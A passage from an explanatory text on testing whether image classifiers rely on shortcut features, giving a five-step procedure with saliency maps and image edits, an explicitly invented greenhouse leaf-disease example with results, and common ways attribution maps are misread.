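OSCAR needs attribute labels and roughly aligned images, and it can only test for shortcuts that someone has already thought of. SpRAy works without attribute labels or a suspected shortcut, but someone has to recognise what the members of each group it finds have in common.

### A working procedure

These studies suggest using maps to find suspects and other evidence to test them. An investigation can proceed as follows:

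1. Form the hypothesis from many maps. Use all the test images or a random sample, cluster the maps if there are too many to read, and count how often the pattern occurs. A few striking examples may be exceptions. State the hypothesis as a feature and a class ("the tag makes the classifier say horse"), and keep other images for the remaining steps.
2. Measure the feature's association with the class by counting how often it occurs in each. If there is none, the classifier may be using the feature as a suppressor, or the map may be marking it only because it is bright, as Clark and colleagues' watermark maps did.
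3. Edit the feature out of images that have it and into images that lack it, and compare the two versions of each image. Record the change in the scores as well as in the label. Removing a feature may change nothing because the object alone is enough for the label, so adding it to images of other classes is often more revealing.
4. Test the classifier on data in which the association is broken, for instance with the feature equally common in all classes. Report the accuracy for every combination of class and feature, because an overall average can hide a group in which the classifier fails.
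5. Repeat the edits on a region of equal size that has no suspicious feature, with the same filling or the same way of pasting. The classifier may be reacting to any disturbance of the image.

### An invented example

This example and its numbers are invented. Staff at a greenhouse train a network to tell diseased leaves from healthy ones, using 1,000 photographs of each. A white card with the plant's number is visible in 600 of the diseased photographs and 200 of the healthy ones. Labelling a leaf diseased whenever the card is visible, and healthy otherwise, would be right 70 per cent of the time. Whether the card is visible carries 0.12 bits of information about the class.

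The test set has 400 photographs, and 160 of them include a card. The developers compute integrated gradients with a black reference and display absolute values. In 136 of the 160, the card's average score is more than twice the average for the whole image. The card is informative and the maps highlight it, so it looks like a shortcut.

They then make paired edits. For the control, they either replace an equal area of background in another corner or paste background where the card would go.

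| Edit | Photographs | Labels changed by the card edit | Labels changed by the control edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the card with background | 160 | 3 | 4 |
| Add a card to photographs labelled "healthy" | 152 | 3 | 2 |

Adding the card changes 3 of 152 labels to "diseased", a spurious score of 0.02. It raises the difference between the "diseased" and "healthy" scores by an average of 0.03, compared with 0.02 for the control. That difference typically varies by about 4 between photographs. The final test uses photographs of 400 new leaves, with cards in half of each class. The network correctly classifies 91 of 100 diseased leaves with a card and 90 of 100 without, and 89 of 100 healthy leaves with a card and 90 of 100 without. If it used the card as evidence of disease, it would be less accurate on healthy leaves with a card and diseased leaves without one.

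The edits show that the card does not have a large effect on this network. The map marked the card because white pixels differ greatly from a black reference, so even small gradients produce high scores. Positive and negative scores on the card nearly cancel, but the map displayed absolute values, which hid this. With only 152 photographs, the true rate at which a card changes the label could still be as high as about 6 per cent. The card is also still informative about the label in the training data, so a new network trained on the same photographs could learn to use it.

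### Misreadings and how to expose them

A classifier may use an area that is blank on the map, and this is easy to miss. The networks that relied on blurred backgrounds had spurious scores above 0.85, but their maps did not reliably show that reliance. People also tend to overlook parts of a photograph that look empty, such as the padding around the aeroplanes. Altering such an area and running the classifier again tests whether the classifier uses it.

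Another mistake is to assume that a highlighted location identifies the concept the network uses. In the study of blond hair, the regions linked to gender included the lower part of the face. That could mean beards, lipstick, the shape of the jaw or something without a name, and Achara and colleagues warn that the networks may not follow such human explanations. Changing one property at a time in the same place can help show which properties matter. When Lapuschkin and colleagues did this with the aeroplane borders, random noise lowered the aeroplane score most, a random plain colour less, and sky blue least. The network was therefore responding to both the lack of structure and the colour.

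Comparing colours between images is misleading when the software scales each map separately. Casper and colleagues point out a related problem in their own illustrations, where cutting off values above 1 after scaling makes scores of 1.2 and 6 look identical. Drawing all the maps on one fixed scale, with the raw scores beside them, exposes both problems.

People also accept a map because it shows what they expected, such as the animal or a hospital tag they already suspected. One check is to train a second network on balanced data, confirm by editing images that it ignores the feature, and then show viewers the same kind of maps from both networks, mixed and unlabeled. If viewers can't tell which maps came from the suspect network, the maps are not evidence that it relies on the feature.
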